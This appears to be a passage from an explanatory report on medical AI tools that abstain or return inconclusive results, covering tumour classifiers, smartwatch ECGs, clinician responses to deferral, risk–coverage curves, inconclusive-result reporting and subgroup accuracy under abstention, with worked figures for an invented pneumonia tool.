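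There were fewer discoveries than the rise from 91 to 184 suggests, because many of the additions subdivide known tumours. A tumour the classifier cannot match may also be a common type. Sill and colleagues, several of whom own shares in the company that sells the classifier, examined 97,213 tumours that the new version could classify with a score of at least 0.7. The old version did not reach that score for 17,464 of them, about a quarter of which were glioblastomas or a well-known type of astrocytoma.

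*Practical implementation of DNA methylation and copy-number-based CNS tumor diagnostics* (Capper, Stichel and colleagues, 2018) describes how Heidelberg's pathologists respond to a low score. They first look at the sample again under the microscope to estimate how much of it is tumour. If little of it is tumour, they accept a lower score as evidence. If there is hardly any sign of tumour, they may sequence the DNA or discuss another biopsy. If the sample is full of tumour cells and the score is still low, they look for mutations typical of the highest-scoring class. If the tumour remains unexplained, they may report it as "not elsewhere classified" and run its data again on a later version of the classifier.

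The meaning of a failed match also depends on the suspected diagnosis. The classifier learned to recognise medulloblastoma, a childhood brain cancer, from many samples, so if a suspected medulloblastoma fails to match, the pathologist should consider other tumours, including one that has spread from elsewhere in the body. Pineocytoma usually fails to match because its methylation closely resembles that of the normal pineal gland, so a failure is little evidence against it. Unclassifiable tumours were disproportionately common in children and in people with hereditary tumour syndromes, so a failed match is a good reason to ask about family history.

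A classifier can sometimes give a broader answer instead of none. In *Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors*, the Heidelberg classifier placed 59 of 75 childhood tumours in a broad group at the 0.9 cutoff, but only 44 in a specific subclass. For the other 15 of those 59, the pathologist still had a broad group to work from. The share of tumours left unclassified also depends on the cutoff. *DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours* counted 5% of 240 tumours as unclassified because they scored below 0.3, but another 17% scored between 0.3 and 0.84. Published "no match" rates are therefore comparable only if they use the same cutoff and level of detail.

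Further work-up takes time. Drexler, Brembach and colleagues (2024), in *Unclassifiable CNS tumors in DNA methylation-based classification*, studied 1,481 patients in Hamburg, 69 of whom had unclassifiable tumours, meaning tumours that scored below 0.3. Doctors took a median of 17 days after surgery to decide on treatment for these 69 patients, compared with 9 days for patients whose tumours scored between 0.3 and 0.84. Among patients with glioblastoma, median survival was 12 months for those with unclassifiable tumours and 16 months for those with scores of 0.84 or more.

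The delay may have contributed to the shorter survival, but the study cannot establish this. Only 22 of the unclassifiable tumours were glioblastomas, and five of these had come back after radiotherapy and chemotherapy, which could itself explain a worse outlook. Drexler and colleagues recommend planning treatment as early as possible if the surgical and microscopic findings already suggest glioblastoma. This is sensible for any abstaining tool, because a missing answer should not delay treatment that the other evidence supports.

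### "Inconclusive" on a smartwatch

Many smartwatches can record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and check it for atrial fibrillation. *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation* combined earlier studies and found that 15% of automatic readings were inconclusive. The rate was 20% for the Apple Watch, 16% for the Withings ScanWatch and 14% for a group of other devices. Rates vary widely between individual studies. *Detection of Arrhythmias Using Smartwatches* describes a study of 222 patients in which 5% of ScanWatch readings were uninterpretable, compared with 31% for the Kardia 6L, a handheld device.

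One common cause of a withheld answer is a heart rate outside the range that the software accepts. The Apple Watch does not classify tracings above 150 beats a minute, but the limit is 120 for the Samsung Galaxy Watch and 100 for the ScanWatch. At 130 beats a minute, a person could get a classification from the Apple Watch but not from the other two. Movement and poor contact can also spoil a recording. The watches in *Smartwatch Electrocardiograms for Automated and Manual Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation* had separate results for "low heart rate", "high heart rate", "poor recording" and "inconclusive recording". These reason codes call for different responses. A poor recording may only need repeating, while a very fast heart rate at rest needs medical attention whatever the rhythm.

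Knowing only that a reading is inconclusive may give the clinician almost no information. *Detection of Arrhythmias Using Smartwatches* describes a study by Racine and colleagues of the Apple Watch in 734 patients, 21% of whom had atrial fibrillation. Sensitivity was 88% and specificity 98% when unclassified tracings were excluded, but 69% and 81% when they were counted as errors. The drops imply that the watch failed to classify about 22% of patients with atrial fibrillation and 17% of those without it. By Bayes' rule, an unclassified tracing raised the probability of atrial fibrillation only from 21% to about 25%.

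The tracing may contain more information than the automatic result. In the comparison of three watches, two heart-rhythm specialists read every tracing without seeing the software's diagnosis. *Reducing the burden of inconclusive smart device single-lead ECG tracings* describes a test of whether a second algorithm could classify more tracings. A reasonable response is to repeat the recording at rest, ask a clinician to read the saved tracing, and take a standard 12-lead ECG if there is still doubt. These steps come from the studies' methods and are not a clinical guideline. Someone who also has chest pain or has fainted needs urgent care, not repeat recordings.

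### Abstention rates as a signal to the hospital

A sudden rise in abstentions can reveal a fault that affects many patients. *RAISE* (2023) points out that some problems, such as the effects of a scanner update or a changing population, may be visible only across a group of patients. Suppose 50 breathless adults arrive each day and the invented tool normally abstains on 10 of them. If the cases are independent, the standard deviation of the daily count is √(50 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 2.8. A day with 19 abstentions would be more than three standard deviations above normal, and someone should look for a cause.

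Counts of abstentions by reason are more sensitive to change than the total. A missing white cell count normally causes about one abstention a day. If it causes six, the total rises only to about 15, which might look like an ordinary busy day, but six for that reason would occur by chance on fewer than one day in 500. The laboratory's data feed has probably failed. A jump in blurred images would suggest a problem with the X-ray machine or the staff using it, and a rise in unfamiliar cases might follow the opening of a clinic that serves a different population.

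The argument for this use of abstentions rests more on such reasoning than on documented incidents. Researchers have mostly monitored the data directly. One method in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) trains a second model to tell recent cases from older ones. If its area under the curve is near 0.5, it cannot tell them apart, so the data have probably not changed much. *CheXstray* (Soin and Merkow, 2022) combined changes in patient characteristics, image records and the pixels of chest X-rays into one measure, which broadly agreed with the diagnostic model's performance. Counting abstentions takes less work, since the tool already produces them, and the reason codes can help locate the problem.

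A tool can be failing even when its abstention rate is steady. A laboratory change may shift every result slightly without moving any patient across a cutoff. A new scanner could make the model more confident in wrong answers, which would lower the rate, so a sudden fall needs checking too. Software updates can also change the rate. When Drexler and colleagues ran their 69 unclassifiable tumours through a newer version of the classifier, it suggested a diagnosis for 46, though only 6 scored above 0.84. *DNA Methylation Profiling in IDH‐Mutant Gliomas* recommends that every report state the classifier version, because a changed result may reflect new categories rather than a change in the tumour. A hospital that tracks abstentions should record the version for the same reason.

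### Wrong reasons and too many messages

A reason code identifies which check failed, but the true cause may be different. When Drexler and colleagues mapped 23 gliomas that the classifier could not identify, 18 lay near a known tumour type. The other five lay among normal tissue samples, which suggests that they contained little tumour. A pathologist who interpreted "no match" as a new disease would have been wrong about most of the 23.

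Messages should therefore state only what the software measured. "The X-ray differs from those used to test this tool" is safer than "This patient has an unusual lung disease". Doctors also need a quick way to record that a stated reason was wrong, so the hospital can count these mistakes and correct the check that causes them.

Frequent abstentions interrupt more people and carry less information. The probability of disease after an abstention cannot exceed P(disease)/P(abstention). Suppose the hospital tightens its limits until the invented tool abstains on 800 of the 1,000 adults. Even if all 200 adults with pneumonia are among the 800, the probability of pneumonia after an abstention is only 25%. Doctors will automatically close a message that appears for four patients in five. The hospital could keep "not assessed" visible in the record for all these patients, but interrupt the doctor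 only when the next step cannot wait.

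## How clinicians react when the model abstains

The cost comparison for the invented pneumonia tool assumed that clinicians decide a withheld case as well as they would without the tool. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias*, the revised version of *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*. Abstention prevented some of the harm that wrong predictions cause, but when the model abstained, clinicians left more sick patients untreated than they had without AI.

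### Hiding 28 predictions out of 135

The clinicians worked in nine US states, and nearly all of them practiced hospital medicine. They assessed real patients with acute respiratory failure. The researchers had chosen 45 such patients from one academic hospital's 2017 admissions, and each could have pneumonia, heart failure, COPD, any combination of these, or none. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record, and their averaged ratings served as the true diagnosis.

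The model made three predictions per patient, 135 in all. A working system would have to estimate which of these were wrong. Jabbour and colleagues instead used the true diagnoses to choose 28 predictions to withhold, so that they could study clinicians' reactions separately from the accuracy of such estimates. About 10% of those 28 predictions were right, compared with 91% of the other 107, which were always shown.

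Each clinician assessed nine patients, the first three without AI. The researchers then introduced the tool and randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see "the model defers to you" in place of the 28 predictions. Three of the remaining six patients had at least one of those predictions. For every patient, clinicians rated the likelihood of all three diseases and chose whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure or steroids for COPD.

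Before they could continue, clinicians in the abstention group also had to confirm that a deferring model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment.

The table shows the results for the 28 predictions. Missed diagnoses and treatments are shares of the decisions where the disease was present, and false positives are shares of those where it was absent.

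| Outcome | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False-positive diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The first version of the paper gave slightly different estimates for two of these rows. It put diagnostic accuracy at 66%, 56% and 64%, and false-positive diagnoses at 27%, 43% and 21%.

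Abstention almost completely undid the harm that wrong predictions had done to diagnostic accuracy, the main outcome the researchers had specified in advance. But clinicians made fewer false-positive diagnoses and missed more diseases. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, though this increase was not statistically significant, and missed treatments rose significantly, from 31% to 42%.

The first version's abstract described these changes as increases of 18% and 35%, which are relative figures. In absolute terms, clinicians missed 7 more diagnoses and 11 more treatments per 100 opportunities. Tang and Chen cite the study as showing that clinicians miss more diagnoses and treatments after an abstention, without mentioning that the two results differ in statistical support.

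Clinicians missed treatments about as often when the model abstained (42%) as when they saw its mostly wrong predictions (41%). For patients who had the disease, a wrong prediction was a score on the "unlikely" side of the scale, and withholding it did not measurably increase treatment. The benefit of abstaining came almost entirely from patients without the disease, for whom unnecessary treatments fell from 55% to 41%.

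This comparison between the two AI groups is more reliable than either group's comparison with no AI. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or growing familiarity with the survey could explain part of the rise from 31% to 42%. Both AI groups saw their cases at the same stage, and participants were randomly assigned to one group or the other.

Clinicians also continued to use the 107 predictions that remained. In these cases, they chose the right treatment 76% of the time without AI, 81% when the model never abstained and 83% when it sometimes did. Weighting both sets of predictions by their size gives an overall treatment accuracy of roughly 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with abstention. Judged only by correct decisions, the abstaining model is therefore the better choice, at least if a hospital can identify bad predictions as well as the researchers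 did when they already knew the answers.

### Why clinicians might undertreat

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read a deferral as the absence of a diagnosis, even though they had passed the check. They also suggest availability bias as an explanation, which is the tendency to judge something more likely when it comes to mind easily. If the screen shows scores for heart failure and COPD but not for pneumonia, a clinician may give more thought to the two diseases with scores.

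An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by withholding all three scores. Availability bias should then have little effect, because no disease would stand out, but clinicians who mistake a deferral for a negative result would probably still undertreat.

A third possible explanation is inexperience with decision-support tools. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in practice, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher with abstention than without AI. Among the 78 who had, it was 2 points higher. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group was older and included more men and more physicians. Profession is unlikely to explain the difference, since missed treatments rose by 11 points among physicians and by 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

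Abstention may also have made the cases seem harder. On a scale from 1 to 4, clinicians rated the difficulty of the affected cases at an average of 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with every prediction shown and 1.27 with abstention. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a similar confusion with heatmaps of model confidence, which can lead clinicians to mistake gaps in a model's knowledge for medical complexity. The differences are small, though, and do not explain why the errors shifted towards undertreatment, since a clinician who finds a case difficult might just as easily give antibiotics to be safe.

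The study was an online survey that took about 20 minutes, and participants received a $50 gift card. They could not examine the patient again, order a scan or ask a colleague, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. On a real ward, clinicians might take more care, but they would also be busier, and few hospitals would make them pass a test on the meaning of the message. About 90% of the participants worked at academic hospitals. The researchers tried only one message, so the results cannot show whether a different one would have prevented the missed treatments.

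### The same accuracy at a higher cost

As the cost comparison for the invented cohort showed, abstention costs more than flagging if clinicians still make 40 errors on the 200 withheld cases but miss 12 pneumonias instead of 5. The experiment suggests that reading the abstention message could itself cause such a shift. With 28 false alarms instead of 35, the costs for the whole cohort become:

```
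clinicians' errors      12 × 20 + 28 × 2    =  296
review                  200 × 0.15          =   30
cost per abstention     326 / 200           =  1.63
total, all 1,000        370 + 326           =  696
```

The clinicians are as accurate as before, but the total rises from 570 to 696, which is more than the 650 for flagging all 200 as pneumonia.

The estimate of 12 missed pneumonias out of 60 assumes that abstention raises the miss rate by 11 percentage points, as in the experiment, taking the invented clinicians from 8% to 19%. If the miss rate instead rises proportionally, by 35%, they would miss about 7 pneumonias rather than the original 5. With false alarms still at 35, an abstention would then cost about 1.2, less than the 1.4 for flagging. The experiment doesn't show which assumption is right for clinicians who miss so few cases, because its own clinicians missed 31% of treatments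 even without AI.

### What to tell people about a deferral

An experiment outside medicine had a more favourable result. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 online participants to look for animals in photographs taken by motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Many showed only grass or a distant shape on the horizon. Each participant judged 80 photographs on which the model had deferred, chosen so that the model's hidden prediction was right exactly half the time.

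Participants saw 20 photographs with each of four kinds of message. Two of the figures below follow from averages in the paper.

| Message | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56% |
| The model deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |

Telling participants only that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues think people may have concentrated harder because they inferred that these photographs were difficult, but the researchers did not record how long participants spent on each one.

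Showing the prediction did harm because people and the model tended to fail on the same photographs. When participants saw no message, they agreed with the model on about 70% of the photographs it classified correctly, so a correct prediction could change few of their answers. They agreed on only 45% of those it got wrong, so a wrong prediction could mislead them more often. Seeing the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points where the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 where it was wrong. People also followed the model more often when they were unsure of their own judgement.

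These results are compatible with those of Jabbour and colleagues because the two studies made different comparisons. Bondi and colleagues compared a deferral message with no message, among people who already knew that a model was involved. Jabbour and colleagues compared decisions made after a deferral message with decisions made before clinicians had seen the tool. A message could be better than unexplained silence and still leave clinicians worse off than with no tool.

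The tasks also differ. The Serengeti model had only one prediction to give or withhold, so no other score on the screen could draw attention away from it. The main comparison was of overall accuracy, which would not reveal a shift from false alarms to missed animals. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the specific effects would hold for other datasets, other uses of AI or people with more expertise. When two experts on the Serengeti pictures took the same survey, the deferral message helped both, but it interacted with the prediction somewhat differently.

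### Showing doubt instead of withholding the answer

Instead of having the model abstain, a hospital could display its uncertain predictions with a warning. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) tested a breast cancer tool that was right about 80% of the time. Participants trusted and agreed with the tool less when it showed low confidence. They also took longer to make a diagnosis, which suggests that low confidence made them more careful. High confidence did not significantly change trust or agreement, but it was associated with slightly worse performance, possibly because participants relied on the tool too much.

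*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* reports 270 evaluations by nine physicians in a test of software that outlines the disease on MRI scans. When the software displayed its uncertainty, the physicians' average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. The display may have directed them to the doubtful parts of the outline. Higher trust and faster reviews are improvements only if physicians still catch the software's mistakes.

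Clinicians interviewed for *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* thought that before a hospital could use the tool, it would need notifications of when to trust the model and when not to. But *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites research in which clinicians struggled to interpret information about uncertainty and sometimes ignored it. Such warnings also leave the model's doubtful output in view, and in the Serengeti experiment, showing that output with the deferral message was worse than showing the message alone.

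### Effects on later advice

When a tool abstains on one case, people may treat its advice on the next case differently. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this on 455 people who made eight decisions about personal finance. For one group, the AI withheld its advice on two decisions and displayed "No advice available," while the other group always received advice. The researchers compared how often people in each group adopted the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, for which both groups got advice.

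Among the 30% of participants who rated their own financial expertise highest, acceptance of the AI's advice was 38.2% if it had always advised and 53.3% if it had sometimes abstained. Among the others, the corresponding figures were 73.4% and 68.1%. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but the fall among the less confident was not. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the rise among the more confident to a lighter mental burden, since people who trust their own judgement find it tiring to weigh every recommendation against it.

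Part of the gap may come from the comparison group. On two decisions midway through the experiment, its AI recommended a good option regardless of what the participant had chosen, so some people who had already chosen well saw advice to switch to an equally good alternative. That could have irritated the more confident participants and made them less receptive to later advice, even if abstention itself had no effect.

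If the result carried over to medicine, abstention might make experienced doctors more willing to use good predictions. But the advice in this experiment was always sound. In a hospital, doctors who became more receptive would also accept more of the confident errors that an abstention rule lets through. There is little sign of a large change in either direction in Jabbour and colleagues' figures, since clinicians used the visible predictions about equally well in both AI groups.

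### When silence reassures

Undertreatment after a deferral resembles a wider problem that Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, call "AI omission trust". They define it as treating a missing alert or a low-risk score as evidence that a patient is safe, regardless of how many sick patients the system misses. Unlike automation bias in their scheme, omission trust occurs when there is no recommendation to examine.

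Their example is a chest X-ray program that detects 95% of lung nodules. When it marks a nodule, the department's rules require the radiologist to have recorded her own opinion first. When it marks nothing, the rules don't require this, and she may look less carefully at an X-ray containing one of the 5% of nodules the program misses. They expect this problem to grow as staff come to trust a system and become busier. The problem would also be hard to detect, because the incident report would record the radiologist's oversight without mentioning the software.

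Karraz and Shahin present omission trust as a hypothesis and have not tested it experimentally. Part of the reaction they describe is reasonable. When a program that finds 95% of nodules finds none, a radiologist should somewhat lower her estimate of the probability that one is present, but it would be an error to lower it too far or to stop looking.

Abstention makes this error more likely if it looks the same as a negative result. If the invented tool left the screen blank both for the 640 patients it cleared and for the 200 on whom it abstained, 75 of those 840 (8.9%) would have pneumonia, compared with 2.3% of the cleared patients. A doctor who had learned to trust blank screens would be wrong about four times as often as she expected.

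A survey of staff who use a fracture-detection tool suggests that they are not always reassured when it finds nothing. Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, surveyed 56 of up to 86 eligible staff in two Danish emergency departments, where the tool draws a red box around a suspected fracture. Of the respondents, 54 said that a detected fracture made them more confident in their assessment. Only 32 felt more confident in ruling out a fracture when the tool found none, and 21 disagreed that they did.

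Jul and colleagues found this surprising because developers usually design such tools to risk false alarms rather than miss fractures, which should make a negative result more reliable than a positive one. More than half of the respondents said that silence reassured them, but the survey suggests that clinicians do not always take it that way. What people report about their confidence may also differ from what they do with a patient.

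With the Danish tool, a result could also be missing by accident. The output appeared an average of eight minutes after the X-ray, and sometimes as long as 23 minutes after. Clinicians who already had the image open had to reopen it to see the result. When the software finished, it added a labelled copy of the X-ray, and only on that copy did the absence of a red box mean "no fracture found". A hurried clinician who looked at the original image could mistake a result that had not arrived for a negative one.

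### Remedies and the evidence for each

Clearer wording is the easiest remedy, and the Serengeti experiment is direct evidence that a short message can improve decisions. It also suggests that a hospital should not show the withheld score beside the message or let doctors reveal it with a button. But correcting a misunderstanding may not be enough in medicine. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had confirmed that a deferral was not a negative result, and they still left more patients untreated. The line "This is not a negative result" in the invented tool's message gives the same information, although it has the advantage of appearing at the moment of decision. None of these experiments tested a message that also gives a reason and a next step.

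A hospital should at least check that staff understand its message before relying on it. Wolczynski and colleagues tried successive versions of their instructions on 360 people until most understood them. A hospital could sensibly do the same, but people who understand instructions may still make poor decisions, so a pilot should measure both understanding and decision quality.

The main evidence for training is that missed treatments rose only slightly among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before. But that experience was not training in abstention, and these clinicians also differed from the others in age and gender. Training may not solve the related problem of bad predictions either. Tang and Chen cite work by Qazi and colleagues (2026) in which biased or overconfident output made clinicians less accurate even after they had been trained in AI. Jabbour and colleagues still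 think formal training could help if it taught clinicians to keep considering a disease after the model defers. Practice cases in which the model defers on a disease the patient has would be an easy way to test this.

Asking doctors to record their own view before seeing the tool's output has better support as a remedy for automation bias. Karraz and Shahin cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this kind of step reduced overreliance on AI without lowering accuracy. They argue that it cannot prevent omission trust, because nothing triggers the step when the tool gives no output. That is true if the step is required only for flagged cases, as in their X-ray example. But if a hospital asked doctors to record their view of every patient before running the tool, it would have that view whether or not the tool gave an output.

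It probably matters whether clinicians record their own estimates before or after they see the model's screen. Jabbour and colleagues had clinicians rate every disease, including the one for which the model had deferred, but only after they had seen the screen, and this did not prevent undertreatment. If a doctor had entered "pneumonia, 60%" beforehand, she would have to change her own figure to be swayed by an abstention, and the software could prompt her to explain the change. This method is untested for abstentions, and an extra entry for every breathless patient takes time, though a hospital could limit it to diseases that are dangerous to miss.

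If none of these measures changes what clinicians do, the hospital can change when the tool abstains. In the recalculated cohort, clinicians miss 20% of pneumonias and raise false alarms for 20% of the other patients. With those error rates and the review cost of 0.15, the earlier formulas have the tool abstain when the probability of pneumonia is between 3.4% and 26%, instead of between 3.5% and 43%. For a patient with a 30% probability, the tool should now display "pneumonia" rather than hand over the case, because her clinicians are too likely to leave her untreated.

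## Measuring and approving a system that does not answer every case

A developer can lower a diagnostic tool's error rate without improving the model, by making it give answers for fewer patients. A hospital comparing two products by accuracy therefore needs to know how many patients each one gave an answer for and what happened to the rest.

### The risk–coverage curve

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage, from a tool that answers only its safest cases to one that answers everybody. Some researchers plot accuracy instead of risk, as Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) do in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. To build the curve, a hospital needs past patients with known diagnoses whom the developers used neither to train the model nor to choose its threshold. There are four steps:

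1. Make the tool answer for every patient, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Sort the answers from safest to riskiest.
3. Set the threshold so strictly that the tool answers only a few of the safest cases, and record the coverage and the error rate.
4. Loosen the threshold in small steps until the tool answers everyone, and plot each pair of figures.

The sorting should match the rule the hospital will use. If the invented pneumonia tool gives a woman a 6% probability of pneumonia, ranking by top probability would count "no pneumonia" as a safe answer, because that answer has a 94% probability of being right. But the tool would withhold it, because the hospital's abstention band starts at 5%. Ranking answers by expected loss makes more sense. Her "no pneumonia" answer has an expected loss of 0.06 × 20, or 1.2, while "pneumonia" for a patient at 52% has an expected loss of 0.48 × 2,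 or 0.96, and so counts as safer.

In the invented cohort, the tool makes 110 errors (11%) if it answers for all 1,000 adults and reports "pneumonia" only at 50% or above. The 200 patients in the abstention band rank last. Withholding their answers leaves 50 errors among 800 patients, a selective risk of 6.25%.

The left end of the curve is the least reliable part because it depends on few patients. If the tool gets 8 of its 400 safest answers wrong, the observed risk is 2%, but the true figure could easily be between 0.9% and 3.9%. The area under the curve averages over coverage levels the hospital will never use, so a tool with a worse area may still be the better purchase if its error rate is lower at the coverage the hospital wants.

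### The error rate of the whole pathway

Selective risk leaves out the patients whom clinicians have to diagnose. The error rate of the whole pathway includes them:

```
pathway error  =  coverage × selective risk
                  + (1 − coverage) × clinicians' error rate on withheld cases

               =  0.80 × 6.25%  +  0.20 × 20%  =  9%
```

In the cohort, the tool makes 50 errors and the clinicians make 40, for a total of 90 in 1,000. Abstention prevents 60 of the tool's errors, but 40 reappear as clinicians' errors, so Tang and Chen's description of deferral as relocating error rather than removing it is about two-thirds right here.

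The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose clinicians err on 20% of the riskiest 200 patients, 15% of the next 200 and 10% of the 200 after that, because the cases get easier. The table shows the result as the hospital makes the tool more cautious.

| Coverage | Tool's errors | Selective risk | Clinicians' errors | Pathway error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 110 | 11% | 0 | 11% |
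| 80% | 50 | 6.25% | 40 | 9% |
| 60% | 24 | 4% | 70 | 9.4% |
| 40% | 8 | 2% | 90 | 9.8% |

The tool is best for patients when it answers 80% of cases. Below that, it hands over cases on which it makes fewer mistakes than the clinicians do. Selective risk, the error rate on the cases the tool answers, keeps falling as coverage drops, so a vendor could still present the tool at 40% coverage as the safest version.

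A buyer should ask for the pathway error, with missed cases and false alarms counted separately. If abstentions lead clinicians to miss more pneumonias but raise fewer false alarms, the pathway error can stay at 9% while harm to patients grows. The buyer also needs the same figures for clinicians working without the tool. A vendor can calculate a risk–coverage curve from stored data, but can measure the pathway error only with clinicians who see the real abstention message.

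### A "Don't Know" band in a diabetes test

*SweetDeep* (Henriques, Elhassar and colleagues, 2025) describes a small neural network that screens for type 2 diabetes using a smartwatch. Participants wore the watch at home for six days and recorded signals such as their heart rhythm about 20 times. The network used each recording, along with the person's age and family history, to estimate the probability of diabetes, then averaged the estimates for each person. The evaluation covered 285 people, 123 of whom had diabetes according to blood tests.

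The network classified 82.5% of people correctly. Henriques and colleagues then had it return "Don't Know" for anyone it scored between 42% and 58%. Excluding these 27 people raised accuracy to 84.5%, sensitivity from 79.7% to 81.1%, and specificity from 84.6% to 87.1%. The researchers caution that these increases are not a real gain in capability.

Counts worked out from their rounded percentages make the point clearer:

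| Screening result | Diabetes | No diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| "Diabetes" | 90 | 19 |
| "Don't Know" | 12 | 15 |
| "No diabetes" | 21 | 128 |

With the band, the network detected 90 of the 123 people with diabetes, down from 98 without it, although the published sensitivity went up. Of the 27 answers that the band withheld, 17 would have been right. The band withheld results from people with and without diabetes at nearly the same rate, so a "Don't Know" result gives almost no information about whether someone has the disease.

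The benefit depends on what the 27 people who receive "Don't Know" do next. If they all have a blood test, the pathway identifies 102 of the 123 people with diabetes and classifies 86% of everyone correctly. If they do nothing, the 12 of them with diabetes go undetected, along with the 21 whom the network wrongly cleared.

The study's results probably look better than they would in use, for two reasons. Henriques and colleagues chose the 42–58% band using the same people they tested it on, setting it to withhold at most 10% of results. They also excluded 153 people with prediabetes, a third of all participants, from the main evaluation. When they ran a version of the network on this group, its scores clustered near both ends of the scale, so many of these borderline patients would have received a confident answer instead of "Don't Know".

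### Inconclusive results as a category of their own

Researchers who study ordinary diagnostic tests have dealt with this problem for decades. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, illustrate it with CT scans for bladder cancer, where 111 results (15%) were inconclusive. Leaving those out gives a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 100%, and 99% of positive results are correct. But doctors would have to examine the bladders of patients with inconclusive scans, just as they would after a positive result. Counting inconclusive scans as positive lowers specificity to 83%, and only 58% of positive results are then correct.

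The remedy is to add a third row, "inconclusive", to the usual table of "positive" and "negative" results, as in the table for SweetDeep. Shinkins and colleagues reserve this row for valid inconclusive results, where the test worked but the result was neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. They would report invalid results, such as those from a contaminated sample, separately with their causes. Repeating the test may fix an invalid result but usually won't change a valid inconclusive one.

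For the invented pneumonia tool, a borderline score is a valid inconclusive result, while a blurred X-ray produces an invalid one. A patient unlike the training cases fits neither category well, because her data are adequate and the problem lies in the model. A results table would ideally give each reason its own row, divided by true diagnosis. Even invalid results can be informative. Shinkins and colleagues cite a heart ultrasound study in which calcium in the valve made the images harder to interpret, so the disease itself contributed to the missing results.

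Under STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, researchers should state how they handled indeterminate results. The EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results* explains this item and recommends reporting how often such results occurred and why. It also describes two extreme analyses: a worst case that counts every indeterminate result as an error, and a best case that counts every one as correct. For SweetDeep, accuracy is 76.5% in the worst case and 86% in the best case, compared with the published 84.5%.

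*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends the worst-case method, under the name "intention to diagnose". This method gives a useful lower limit, but it is too harsh to be the only figure for a tool that defers, since a "Don't Know" followed by a blood test is not a missed diagnosis. Shinkins and colleagues have a better principle, which is to analyse inconclusive results by what would happen to those patients in practice.

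Many studies do not report enough for a reader to do any of this. Shinkins and colleagues combined 22 reviews of 1,156 diagnostic studies and found that only 35% adequately reported whether inconclusive results had occurred. The share ranged from 0% to 66% across reviews, perhaps partly because reviewers interpreted the requirement differently. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy* examined 114 studies from 2015 and 2019 and found that fewer than 20% explained how the researchers had handled these results. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, found that most of the articles it covered on inconclusive results did not distinguish between the different kinds.

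### When the average improves and a group gets worse

A threshold can lower the overall error rate while raising the error rate for some patients. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 adults in the invented cohort have sickle cell disease, which can cause lung damage that looks like pneumonia on an X-ray.

| Patients | Errors if the tool answers everyone | Errors after it withholds 20% of answers |
|---|---|---|
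| 100 with sickle cell disease | 30 of 100 (30%) | 26 of 80 (32.5%) |
| 900 others | 80 of 900 (8.9%) | 24 of 720 (3.3%) |
| All | 110 of 1,000 (11%) | 50 of 800 (6.25%) |

The tool withholds the same share of answers in both groups, so a hospital that compared only abstention rates would find nothing wrong. But most of the tool's mistakes on patients with sickle cell disease have confidence scores above the threshold, so the tool does not withhold them.

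Jones and colleagues explain this with a quantity called the margin. It is the model's confidence when the answer is right and minus the confidence when it is wrong, on a scale where 0 means a probability of 50% and 1 means about 88%. With a threshold of τ, the model abstains on every case with a margin between −τ and τ. Its accuracy on the rest is:

```
P(margin ≥ τ)  /  [ P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ) ]
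```

Suppose most patients' margins follow a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Accuracy is 84% if the model answers everyone and 96% if τ is 1. For a group with the same spread but an average of −0.5, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%, because it removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove more generally that if the margins are symmetric around their average, the accuracy without abstention and one condition on the shape of the curve determine whether accuracy steadily rises or falls as τ increases.

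They tested this on five datasets where models were known to learn misleading shortcuts. In one, the model looked for fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in patients without one. These patients most need the diagnosis because their condition may still be undetected and untreated.

Average accuracy improved with abstention on all five datasets, but results varied for the group on which each model was least accurate. That group's accuracy fell steadily on a task about hair colour in photographs, and sometimes rose and sometimes fell on chest X-rays. On a language task, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered half the cases, but accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them widened.

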